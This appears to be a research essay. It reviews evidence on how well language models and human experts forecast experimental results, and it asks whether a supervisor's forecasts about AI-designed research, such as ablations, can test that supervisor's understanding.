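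No *SciPredict* scores seem to have appeared for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or the other models of 2026. An April 2026 copy of the Sehwag and colleagues leaderboard lists the same 15 models as the paper, and the newest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from December 2025. Newer models would probably do better, since general ability seems to help somewhat. Among the 15, accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But a higher score from a newer model would be difficult to interpret, because the answers may have leaked into its training data.

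In a summary for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Sehwag and colleagues conclude that AI isn't yet reliable enough to guide scientists on which experiments to pursue. That conclusion is fair for the models and fields they tested, but it doesn't extend to machine learning, where 2026 models' forecasts are already good enough to help decide which experiments to run first.

### Where models do well: the social sciences

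*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate an experiment's participants instead of asking the model to predict the result. GPT-4 read the material that one group had received, then answered as members of a representative sample of Americans might. It did the same for the other groups. The predicted effect was the difference between the groups' average simulated answers.

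They compared these predictions with 469 effects from 70 survey experiments, which had 119,330 participants. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies were published. An earlier working paper with slightly different counts, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, as good as or better than that of human forecasters. This correlation corresponds to picking the larger of two effects about 82% of the time, under the same normal approximation as for the machine learning studies.

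GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't show. This error doesn't stop someone from using the predictions to pick the most persuasive of several messages, but it could make that message seem worth its cost when it isn't.

Simulated participants can also give realistic answers without giving the right effect. Suppose 60% of people support a policy before reading a message and 63% support it afterwards. A model that predicts 61% and 60% is within three points both times, but it has the effect backwards. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, used data on 11 interventions from 59,508 people in 62 countries and found that models reproduced the general pattern of people's responses but not the effects of the interventions on those responses.

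The models' accuracy also depends on the kind of effect and on the study's topic and setting. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect whose size depends on something else, as when anger harms a woman's reputation more than a man's. In another study, described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of field experiments with about 78% accuracy but did worse on those involving gender or settings outside the West.

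The most detailed comparison with experts concerns anger at work. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, used 24 effects from an experiment with 7,665 participants in 23 countries. Participants rated a man or a woman who had reacted to a workplace incident with or without anger, on six traits such as warmth, competence and dominance. Each effect is the change that anger made to the rating of one trait, for one combination of the rated person's gender and the participant's. None of the results had been published, so leakage is very unlikely.

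| Forecasters | Correlation of the averaged forecast with the results | Average squared error of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, 50 runs | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, 43 runs | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| University participants before any help, later given a chatbot | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| University participants before any help, later given internet search | 0.84 | 0.17 |

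GPT-4 and the researchers did about equally well. With only 24 effects, the margin of error for both correlations is wide, running from about 0.7 to 0.95. Predicting the pattern of effects also seems to require little expertise. One group of university participants reached a correlation of 0.92 without any help, although their larger errors show that they misjudged the sizes of the effects. Gender mattered much less than researchers had expected, so the high correlations come mostly from differences between the six traits. It is easy to guess that an angry person will seem less warm and more out of control. This may be why models do well in the social sciences generally. Their training text is full of people reacting to one another, and ordinary people can answer many of the questions.

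In a second study, Lippert and colleagues had 223 university participants make forecasts, then let them revise their answers using either a GPT-4 chatbot or ordinary internet search. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with search. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, but the two improvements did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot helped more than search. GPT-4 working alone had a median error of 0.09, so the people who could consult it would have done much better by copying its forecasts.

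### What seems to decide who wins

The comparisons with experts differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain the results.

| Test | What forecasters gave | Models | Experts | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Choice between two | 81.4% (average of 15) | 63.4% | Individuals, on topics from across neuroscience |
| Pairs of AI research ideas | Choice between two | 64.4% (fine-tuned) | 48.9% | Majority of five, about nine minutes per answer |
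| *SciPredict*, multiple choice | One of three or four options | 36.2% (best of 15) | 26.5% | One person per question |
| *SciPredict*, free answers | A result in their own words | 22.4% (same model) | 22.1% | One person per question |
| Anger at work | 24 effect sizes | Correlation 0.89 | Correlation 0.87 | Average of 119 researchers |

Models lead experts by the most when they choose from a list of possible results. The two *SciPredict* rows are the best evidence for this, because they compare the same model with the same group of experts. Nearly every model's accuracy fell when Sehwag and colleagues changed the multiple-choice questions to free-response ones. They didn't repeat this with the experts, whose accuracy might have fallen as much. If the pattern holds, models have a larger advantage in choosing between two planned experiments than in describing what a new one will show.

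Differences between fields are harder to interpret. In *SciPredict*, the best model's lead is almost entirely in chemistry, but the group of chemists may have been weak. Models may likewise do well in social science as much because the questions are easy as because of the field.

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in predicting the results of AI research ideas from about 52% to 77% on the full test set. The models tested on *SciPredict* had no such training, so their scores may understate what a specialised system could do. However, this training needs many past comparisons, and these are easier to collect from machine learning papers, which share benchmarks, than from chemistry papers that each measure something different.

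Whether a model beats the humans can also depend on the human baseline. In the study of anger at work, the median researcher's forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, and averaging the forecasts of all 119 researchers raised this to 0.87. GPT-4 gained less from averaging, rising from a median of 0.79 for a single run to 0.89 for 50. On correlation, a typical run of GPT-4 clearly beats a typical researcher, but the two are level when everyone's forecasts are averaged. The median squared error was 0.09 for both individual researchers and single runs. A supervisor usually forecasts alone, so the comparison between individuals is closer to the supervisor's position, but these researchers were predicting an experiment they hadn't worked on.

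## The case for using a supervisor's forecasts as a test of understanding

The comparisons between models and experts measure who predicts better, but a person's forecasts may also show how well that person understands the system. Someone who understands a system should be able to say what it will do next, or what it would do if one part were different, and someone who doesn't will tend to get such questions wrong. This is the case for using forecasts as an understanding test, a measure of how well a person understands a system. Researchers who study pilots and other operators have asked such questions since the late 1980s. A similar test later became a standard way to judge explanations of AI models, and some philosophers argue that understanding is largely the ability to answer such questions.

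### Endsley's freeze-and-query method

Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure perception, comprehension and projection, the three levels of situation awareness. She describes it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995).

The researchers first write a list of questions covering everything an operator needs to know to do the job. During the test, they freeze the simulation at random moments and blank the displays, and the operator answers a random selection of the questions from memory, guessing where necessary. The simulation resumes after a fixed time. No freeze comes in the first three to five minutes or within a minute of another, and operators practise on three to five freezes before the test.

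The simulator's computer records the true situation at each freeze. An answer counts as right if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour above or below an aircraft's actual speed. An unanswered question counts as wrong. The computer may not have the answers to questions about comprehension or projection, so an expert who can see all the information decides the correct answer.

The random choices prevent operators from preparing. When people know what the questions will cover, they shift their attention to those topics, so an apparent improvement in one area may just reflect neglect of another. Endsley calls the method direct because it "taps into the operator's perceptions rather than infers them from behaviors". Results alone are a poor guide to awareness, because a pilot can win a simulated fight by luck or lose it despite a clear picture of the situation.

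Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000), in *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, used the method with ten experienced air traffic controllers. For one projection question, the controllers had to identify which pairs of aircraft had lost or would lose their safe separation if they stayed on their current courses. The screen was blank, so the controllers had to remember each aircraft's position and movement, then work out where it would be some minutes later.

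The controllers' job in this study resembled supervising AI research, because they had to watch a system that mostly ran itself and notice the one case where it would fail. The pilots chose their own routes and kept their own distance from one another. The controllers could issue warnings and advice, which the pilots could ignore. Almost all the aircraft stayed safely apart without help, but each scenario contained one pair that would not do so unless the controller stepped in.

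Forecasts of experiments would have an advantage over SAGAT's projection questions, because the result of the experiment provides the right answer. SAGAT sometimes needs an expert to decide the right answer, and there may be no such expert for a system that an AI designed.

### How well the method works

SAGAT has more evidence behind it than any other measure of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, compares 38 tools and suggests SAGAT as current best practice. The main evidence is a 2021 analysis by Endsley herself. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness in 85.5% of the 152 studies where theory predicted one, for example between two displays or between experts and novices. The figure was 94% for the 64 studies that used the method as she intended.

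These figures show that SAGAT can distinguish between groups or conditions. Testing a supervisor also requires one person's score to be reliable, and there is much less evidence for that. Endsley's chapter cites data showing that four people's scores were consistent across two sets of trials. In a study of nursing students, the internal consistency of the questions (how far people who did well on one question also did well on the others) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

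*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Among the air traffic controllers, individual SAGAT questions predicted most of the objective performance measures, but the combined score predicted none of them. With ten controllers and many questions, some of those links could be due to chance. Still, a combined score can hide what a person does and doesn't know, for example if a supervisor understands how an AI selected its training data but has no idea how its training procedure works.

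A common objection is that the freezes disturb the people being tested. Endsley had six former military fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the rest, they were told a freeze might happen, and it did in half of them. The pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They were shot down slightly more often when a freeze was possible but didn't happen, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22).

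The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, especially since the analysis treated the 90 missions as independent when only six people flew them. The air traffic controllers later rated the freezes as moderately intrusive. Asking for forecasts should be less intrusive in research, because an experiment may take hours or days and a supervisor can write down a forecast before it starts.

### Judging explanations by people's predictions

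Interpretability research, which studies how AI models arrive at their outputs, uses prediction to judge explanations. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output. A good explanation should improve their predictions, a property usually called simulatability.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, such as whether it will approve a particular loan application. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if the model rejected an application, the person might predict whether it would still reject it if the applicant earned $5,000 more.

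The best-known experiment of this kind, in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), tested five explanation methods on two tasks, one with text and one with tables of personal data. Participants predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the gain in accuracy measured how much the explanations had helped. To Hase and Bansal's knowledge, nobody had measured counterfactual simulatability for machine learning models before. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used small classifiers rather than language models.

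The experiment was also designed so that participants couldn't succeed without learning about the model. The explanations were for different examples from those in the test, because an explanation can give away the output it explains. The test included enough cases where the model was wrong that participants couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

Few of the explanations clearly helped. One method improved predictions on the tabular data, and another improved them in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them, so an explanation can seem good to a reader without making the model more predictable.

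Researchers still use the method, now with language models that explain their answers in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two tests. A two-phase forward test measures whether people predict better after seeing explanations, and a counterfactual test makes small, controlled changes to the questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares a model's own written reasons with verbal descriptions of which parts of the input influenced its output.

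Language models now make some of the predictions alongside the human participants. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare explanations, because any competent reader can make the predictions. A test of a supervisor instead holds the system and its documentation fixed and measures how much a particular person has understood, so a language model can't take that person's place.

### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

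The philosopher of science Henk de Regt gives a reason to think that such predictions measure understanding itself rather than something that tends to accompany it. On his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. A physicist who understands how gases behave can say, without solving an equation, that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects this ability with predicting how something would behave in circumstances that have not occurred.

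The word "qualitatively" in de Regt's account is a reason to ask about the direction of an effect, its rough size, or which of two changes will matter more, rather than exact amounts. Someone can understand why a change will help without knowing whether it will help by 2% or 3%, so accepted ranges as narrow as some of those in *SciPredict* would be too strict for a test of understanding.

De Regt treats this ability as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and as best suited to theories with a mathematical form. Under his criterion, good forecasts would therefore be evidence that a supervisor understands, but poor forecasts wouldn't prove a lack of understanding. Some systems are too noisy or complicated for anyone to predict, so a test should include only questions that a well-informed person could answer.

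In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), including De Regt, develop the account into a plan for a test. They hold that "genuine understanding should be recognized as an ability to perform certain tasks", whatever goes on inside the person or machine. Teachers already judge students by their answers, without inspecting their brains.

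The plan has three types of question, here applied to a weight bouncing on a spring:

| Type of question | Ability that it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | Having the relevant information | How long does one bounce take? |
| Why | Producing an explanation | Why does a heavier weight bounce more slowly? |
| What if | Working out what a change would do | What would happen with a stiffer spring, or if the spring broke? |

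Barman and colleagues consider what-if questions the most demanding. A person can memorise a fact or repeat an explanation, but answering a what-if question also requires knowing when the explanation applies. They would keep the easier questions too, because what-if questions alone would not separate partial understanding from none. Likewise, if a supervisor forecasts badly, a few what and why questions would show whether the supervisor lacks basic information about the system or has it but can't use it.

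By this account, the same standard applies to people and machines, so an AI that answers more what-if questions correctly than its supervisor understands more. If the supervisor uses an AI model as an aid, the score measures what the two understand together. To measure what the supervisor understands alone, testers have to take the AI away, much as SAGAT blanks the displays.

Barman and colleagues proposed the benchmark but did not build it. Middlebrooks writes in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that in November 2025 de Regt was still exploring a common measure for humans and machines.

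The closest philosophical match to testing a supervisor is a criterion for understanding technology. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, De Jong and De Haro (2025) adapt de Regt's criterion for scientific theories to artefacts. In their version, an artefact is intelligible to people if they can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. For an experimental system, this is close to predicting the outcome of an experiment.

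De Jong and De Haro also argue that how much a person needs to understand depends on their role. A taxi driver understands a car well enough to drive it but perhaps not well enough to repair it. De Jong and De Haro distinguish between operating an artefact, designing one for a given purpose, and finding new purposes that technology could serve. They match each role with its own what-if questions, about changes in an artefact's structure, performance or suitability for a purpose.

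The understanding that a supervisor of AI-built research needs depends on the supervisor's role. An operator's understanding may be enough if the supervisor only uses a system that the AI designed. A supervisor who has to decide whether the design is sound also needs some of a designer's understanding, and the relevant questions are about what would happen if parts of the system were changed or removed. De Jong and De Haro developed their account for physical devices and think it can be extended to software with further theoretical work.

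### Forecasts compared with self-ratings

Asking supervisors whether they understand a system is easy but unreliable, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. The most common self-rating scale for situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared it with SAGAT or similar tests found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings measure people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. People who did well on a task may also rate their awareness higher afterwards, whatever it was at the time.

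Self-ratings carry some information. Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag, in another chapter of the volume by Garland and Endsley, report ratings of the situation awareness of 238 F-15 fighter pilots. Supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of fellow pilots. Pilots' ratings of themselves correlated at 0.45 with the supervisors' ratings and 0.57 with those of their fellow pilots. The colleagues agreed closely, but they had flown with the pilots and knew the job well. If an AI built the system, a supervisor's colleagues may understand it no better than the supervisor does, so their ratings may not be a good alternative to a test.

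People especially overestimate how well they can explain things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how each device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Barman and colleagues cite the finding to support separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself.

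Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), argue that AI tools could lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. A supervisor faces a similar risk, because an AI system can clearly explain its own design on request, and it is easy to mistake following the explanation for understanding the design.

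Asking supervisors for an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil asked their participants, can expose the problem. But a supervisor can repeat the AI's explanation, and someone has to judge whether the answer is any good. A forecast about an experiment that nobody has run is harder to copy from the AI, provided that the supervisor hasn't seen the AI's own forecast. The supervisor also has to commit to an answer that can turn out to be wrong, and can't adjust it to fit the result once it is recorded, whereas people who rate their awareness after a task may adjust their ratings in this way.

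### Removing a component that an AI designed

Researchers often find out what a component contributes by removing it and running the system again, which is called ablation. A supervisor could forecast the result first. In a hypothetical example, an AI adds two components to a standard procedure for training a small language model. One is a filter that removes repeated passages from the training data, and the other is a penalty for memorising long passages. The model answers 62% of a set of test questions correctly, compared with 55% under the standard procedure. The AI reports both scores and describes the components, but doesn't say how much each one contributes. The supervisor then forecasts the score with the penalty but without the filter.

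A supervisor who doesn't see how the components are related might split the seven-point gain evenly and forecast 58.5%. Another might notice that both components address the model's tendency to memorise repeated text instead of learning from it. This supervisor would expect the penalty alone to produce most of the gain, and might forecast 61%. The team then trains the model several times without the filter, and the average score is 61.4%. If the test accepts forecasts within one point of the result, only the second supervisor passes. Yet both could have described the filter accurately and might have said that they understood it.

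A single answer is weak evidence. The score could plausibly have been anywhere from 55% to 62%, so a random guess in that range would be within one point of the result up to 29% of the time. Someone who guessed on ten such questions would get six or more right at most about 4% of the time.

Follow-up questions can test whether the supervisor had the right reason. If the penalty makes up for the missing filter, it may stop doing so when the training data contains far more repetition. The second supervisor should therefore be able to predict roughly how the score would change if half the data consisted of repeated passages, while someone who reached 61% by luck would have no basis for that prediction.

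Much of the procedure can come from the earlier tests. As in SAGAT, the team would list all the components and draw the questions at random, so that supervisors couldn't study only the parts they expected to come up. Supervisors would answer without access to the AI or to records of the same ablation. The questions should include some components whose removal makes no difference or helps, as Hase and Bansal included cases where the model was wrong. Otherwise, a supervisor could do well by always forecasting a lower score. The team would also need to repeat some runs to see how much the score varies by chance, and use that variation to set the accepted range.

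The same questions could show whether the AI's explanations help. Barman and colleagues suggest measuring a teacher's success by testing the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material each time. With the AI as teacher and the supervisor as student, the supervisor would forecast one set of ablations after reading the code and a second set after the AI had explained its design. Some supervisors should get more time with the code instead of the explanation, because people may improve through practice alone.

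None of the researchers discussed in this section tested people on research that an AI had designed, and it isn't clear that anyone else has. Endsley's operators worked in simulations that the designers understood, and the participants in interpretability studies predicted the outputs of finished models. Even if the test works as intended, people can dispute how much understanding a correct forecast proves, and scoring becomes harder when the AI forecasts better than the supervisor. But a first trial would take little extra work, because laboratories already run ablations and a supervisor would only need to spend a few minutes writing down a forecast before each one.

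## The case that good forecasts and understanding come apart

A supervisor can forecast an experiment correctly without knowing why it will turn out that way, or forecast it wrongly despite knowing exactly how the system works. Either possibility weakens the case for using forecasts to test understanding. Statisticians have written about both for decades, but there is little direct evidence from human forecasters. Most of it comes from one study, in which virologists forecast a laboratory trial less accurately than people chosen for their forecasting record.

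### Explaining and predicting

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) defines explanatory modelling as using statistics to test a causal theory, and predictive modelling as using statistics to predict new observations. An explanatory model has to match the real causes, while a predictive model only has to give predictions close to the new data and doesn't need to be interpretable.

Suppose an AI has spent six months improving a training program. Each version is longer than the last and scores higher. A supervisor who has never opened the program forecasts each score quite well from the number of lines. Then the AI deletes 2,000 lines that the program never runs. The supervisor forecasts a lower score, but the score stays the same. The supervisor didn't know what the program does, and six months of good forecasts hadn't revealed this.

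Shmueli treats explanatory and predictive power as separate dimensions, so a theory can have much of one and little of the other. Ptolemaic astronomy predicted well enough for sailors to navigate by it long after scientists had shown it to be wrong. Darwin's theory of evolution is a great scientific advance, although Shmueli counts it among the theories whose predictive accuracy nobody can test.

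Models that predict equally well can also imply different causes. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for an equation. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them produce equations with errors within 1% of the smallest, though each equation implies that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data. Two supervisors could likewise forecast equally well while disagreeing about which of an AI's components matter.

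Breiman thought the obvious way to judge a model of nature was to compare its outputs with nature's, and he advised researchers to get accurate predictions first and work out the reasons later. On a letter-recognition task, a single decision tree was wrong 12.4% of the time, while a "forest" that combined the votes of many trees was wrong 3.4% of the time. He gave the single tree an A+ for interpretability and the forest an F, but still preferred the forest. His advice is sensible for someone who needs good predictions, but a laboratory that tests its supervisors may already get those from the AI. It tests them to find out whether a person could notice that the AI's design is unsound.

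### High scores without understanding

A supervisor can forecast well just by counting past results. If 80 of the last 100 changes that an AI proposed improved the system, a supervisor who always forecasts an improvement will be right about 80% of the time. A more observant supervisor might notice that proposals with many caveats tend to fail. That is useful knowledge about how the AI writes, but not about how the system works. A supervisor can also repeat what the AI wrote in its design notes. Taking the AI away during the test doesn't prevent this if the supervisor read the notes the week before.

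Language models can forecast well without giving reasons that anyone can check. The fine-tuned system that Wen and colleagues built picked the better research idea 77% of the time without giving an argument. Models trained on reversed text did as well on BrainBench as ordinary ones, although they could not have worked forwards from the method to the result. In both cases, we can't tell from the score how the model reached its answers, and a model that gives no argument may still understand the research.

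None of this is direct evidence about people. A supervisor can't absorb thousands of weak statistical patterns as a model can, so a person who forecasts well on varied questions may need a simpler picture of how the system works. But people also have shortcuts that those models lacked, such as knowing whose projects usually succeed. The models scored well on some tests without having usable reasons, but only experiments with people could show how often supervisors do the same.

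### Knowing the mechanism and still being wrong

A supervisor who knows exactly what a component does can still predict a result wrongly because of random variation. Suppose the component raises a model's score by 0.4 points on average, but the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team compares one run with the component to one without, the run with the component scores higher only 61% of the time, so even this supervisor can't expect to predict the winner more often than that. If the team averages 25 runs of each version, the figure rises to 92%.

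Small effects can even put the true theory at a disadvantage. Shmueli uses a standard result that splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Bias is the error from using the wrong model. Estimation variance is the error from having to fit the model to a limited amount of data. Leaving out a real cause adds bias, but it also removes an effect that the forecaster would have had to estimate. If half of n past runs included the component, d is its true effect and σ is the standard deviation between identical runs, ignoring the component gives better forecasts on average whenever

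σ²/n > (d/2)².

With d = 0.4 and σ = 1, this holds for any n below 25. After ten runs, estimating the effect adds 0.10 to the expected squared error, while ignoring it adds 0.04. A forecaster who wrongly believes the component does nothing will therefore predict better than one who knows it matters but has to estimate how much. In Shmueli's general version of the condition, the simpler, false model also has an advantage when the causes are closely correlated, which is common when an AI changes several things at once.

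A theory can also be false in its details and still explain an event. *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* gives the example of the Newtonian account of a falling ball, which treats the ball and the Earth as points and ignores air resistance. The account still explains the fall because these simplifications hardly affect it. A supervisor with a similarly simplified picture of an AI's design may understand it well enough to judge it, yet fail to forecast a result to the nearest tenth of a point.

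Some systems are too sensitive for anyone to predict in detail. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3% of the data could produce a very different decision tree with almost the same error. He had helped to develop the method and could have forecast the new tree's error, but he could hardly have predicted which variables it would use. A test of understanding should therefore cover features of a system that are stable between runs.

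### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The main evidence from people concerns a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

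Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict these two figures. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Each ratio in the last column is the second figure divided by the first.

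| Forecast or result | Without language models | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Assumption in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecast fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated the novices, the virologists by far the most. Luck can't explain the virologists' error, because with so few successes the true rates were very unlikely to exceed about 15% in either half of the trial.

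The differences between the groups of forecasters are less certain. None was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the virologists' forecasts for the novices with language models came close (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. They also ranked all the forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time.

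This result comes from one trial. The novices did badly, so anyone who tended to forecast low would probably have done well on many of the questions at once. If 30% and 40% of the novices had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting expertise may help more than domain expertise here, but they don't draw a firm conclusion from one noisy result.

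Even if the superforecasters really were better, that might not reflect a general skill separate from knowledge. The virologists knew the laboratory work, but the question was about novices who had eight weeks to do it without instruction and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. People who have done such work for years may forget how hard it was at first. The virologists may also have underestimated how quickly success rates fall when someone has to complete several tasks. A forecaster who gives novices a two-thirds chance on each of three independent tasks should forecast about 30% for all three, which was the virologists' median.

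Of the 76 people without language models, 42 grew the cells, but only five of those 42 also completed the other two tasks. Even after consulting experts and running a pilot, Hong and colleagues had expected growing the cells to be harder than it was and the other tasks to be easier. People can evidently know virology without knowing where beginners get stuck. Parry and colleagues didn't measure how well anyone understood the trial, so their results can't distinguish understanding the trial from forecasting it.

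The superforecasters came much closer to the overall success rates, but the virologists may have been closer on how much the language models would help. The virologists' median forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3 between the success rates with and without the models, compared with 2.0 for the superforecasters. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of all the tasks estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks. But the margin of error, 0.69 to 2.35, includes both groups' ratios, and a ratio of two medians need not match what a typical member of the group believed. The trial therefore can't show which group better understood the models' effect. In percentage points, the two groups forecast similar improvements of 10 and 8.

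A forecaster could also have been right about how language models help and wrong about the main outcome. The novices with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and fell behind only in the final completion of the DNA task. Someone who expected the models to help beginners get further would have been right about most steps, but would probably have forecast more completions too. Even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would show no advantage roughly one time in eight.

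Accurate forecasters of the trial also disagreed about the wider danger. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% among all forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 most accurate. The middle half of those 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. When 65 of the original forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. As with Breiman's equations, people who agreed about the data could hold very different views of what lay behind them.

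### Questions that are harder to answer without understanding

Defenders of the test can reply that these problems come from badly chosen questions. One remedy is to ask what would happen if someone deliberately changed part of the system, as accounts of understanding based on what-if questions recommend. Predictions based on surface patterns often fail after such a change because it separates things that used to go together. In the example of the growing program, the supervisor who only counts lines would get a question about deleting unused code wrong.

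This remedy works best for unfamiliar changes. A supervisor who has seen 50 changes to the learning rate can forecast the effect of the next one from memory, and language models already predict the effects of many changes to machine learning programs fairly well. The effect also has to be large enough to stand out from random variation. If both conditions hold, a correct forecast is good evidence that the supervisor isn't relying on a simple pattern from past results. It is still no evidence against copying, because an AI can answer what-if questions too.

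Asking for reasons helps less than one might expect. In the follow-up study with small models, a variant that gave coherent arguments was no more accurate than one whose arguments had become superficial. Mule and colleagues also trained a variant on GPT-5's arguments, using only the 1,369 of 2,125 that reached the right answer. After further training, this variant also gave coherent arguments, but it scored 68.9%, slightly below the other two.

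People may differ from these models, but they can repeat the AI's reasons. A supervisor with good practical judgment may also forecast correctly for reasons that are hard to put into words, so strictly requiring reasons would be unfair to that person. Reasons are most useful when they commit the supervisor to a further forecast.

Several linked questions make use of this. In a hypothetical test, a supervisor who understands the design answers 85% of the questions correctly, and one who follows a surface pattern answers 60%. One correct answer multiplies the odds that the supervisor understands by 0.85/0.60, or about 1.4. Four correct answers multiply them by

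(0.85/0.60)⁴ ≈ 4.0,

so even odds become 4 to 1. This assumes that the answers are independent. If a single lucky idea gives the right answer to all four questions, they are worth little more than one. The questions should therefore follow from the same mechanism but require different answers, so that a wrong picture of it fails on at least one of them.

A question on which the surface pattern points to the wrong answer can provide as much evidence of understanding as four ordinary questions. If a supervisor who understands the research gets such a question right 85% of the time, and one who follows the pattern gets it right only 20% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds that the supervisor understands by 0.85/0.20, or 4.25.

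The comparison that Wen and colleagues used to look for shortcuts can also give an estimate of how much a forecaster relies on a surface feature. Let w be the share of questions on which the forecaster just follows the feature, and a the accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy when the feature is right = w + (1 − w)a,

accuracy when the feature is wrong = (1 − w)a,

and the difference between the two is w. For their system, with averages of 81.3% and 68.5%, w would be about 13% for a typical feature. The true share may be lower, because pairs on which an attractive feature misleads may be harder for other reasons too.

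A laboratory could estimate w for a supervisor in the same way, but it would need many questions. With 20 of each kind, the margin of error would be about 27 percentage points either way, so the test would detect only heavy reliance on a pattern. The test-setters would also have to guess which patterns the supervisor uses, and to mix misleading questions with ordinary ones so that a supervisor couldn't do well by always rejecting the obvious answer.

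A test that combines unfamiliar changes, linked questions and misleading surface patterns can make a good score much stronger evidence of understanding. These features help less with interpreting a bad score, which is evidence of poor understanding only if someone who understands the system could answer the questions. To prevent copying, the laboratory should also take the AI away and ask about changes that the AI hasn't already discussed.

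### What a model's higher score implies about a supervisor

Shmueli suggests using the accuracy of predictive models to estimate how predictable something is. An explanatory theory that predicts much less well than the best predictive model probably has room for improvement. Supervisors can compare themselves with an AI in the same way. If the AI answers 80% of a large set of questions correctly and the supervisor answers 60% from the same information, noise can't explain all of the supervisor's mistakes. The AI found something in that information, or in its training, that the supervisor missed or didn't know.

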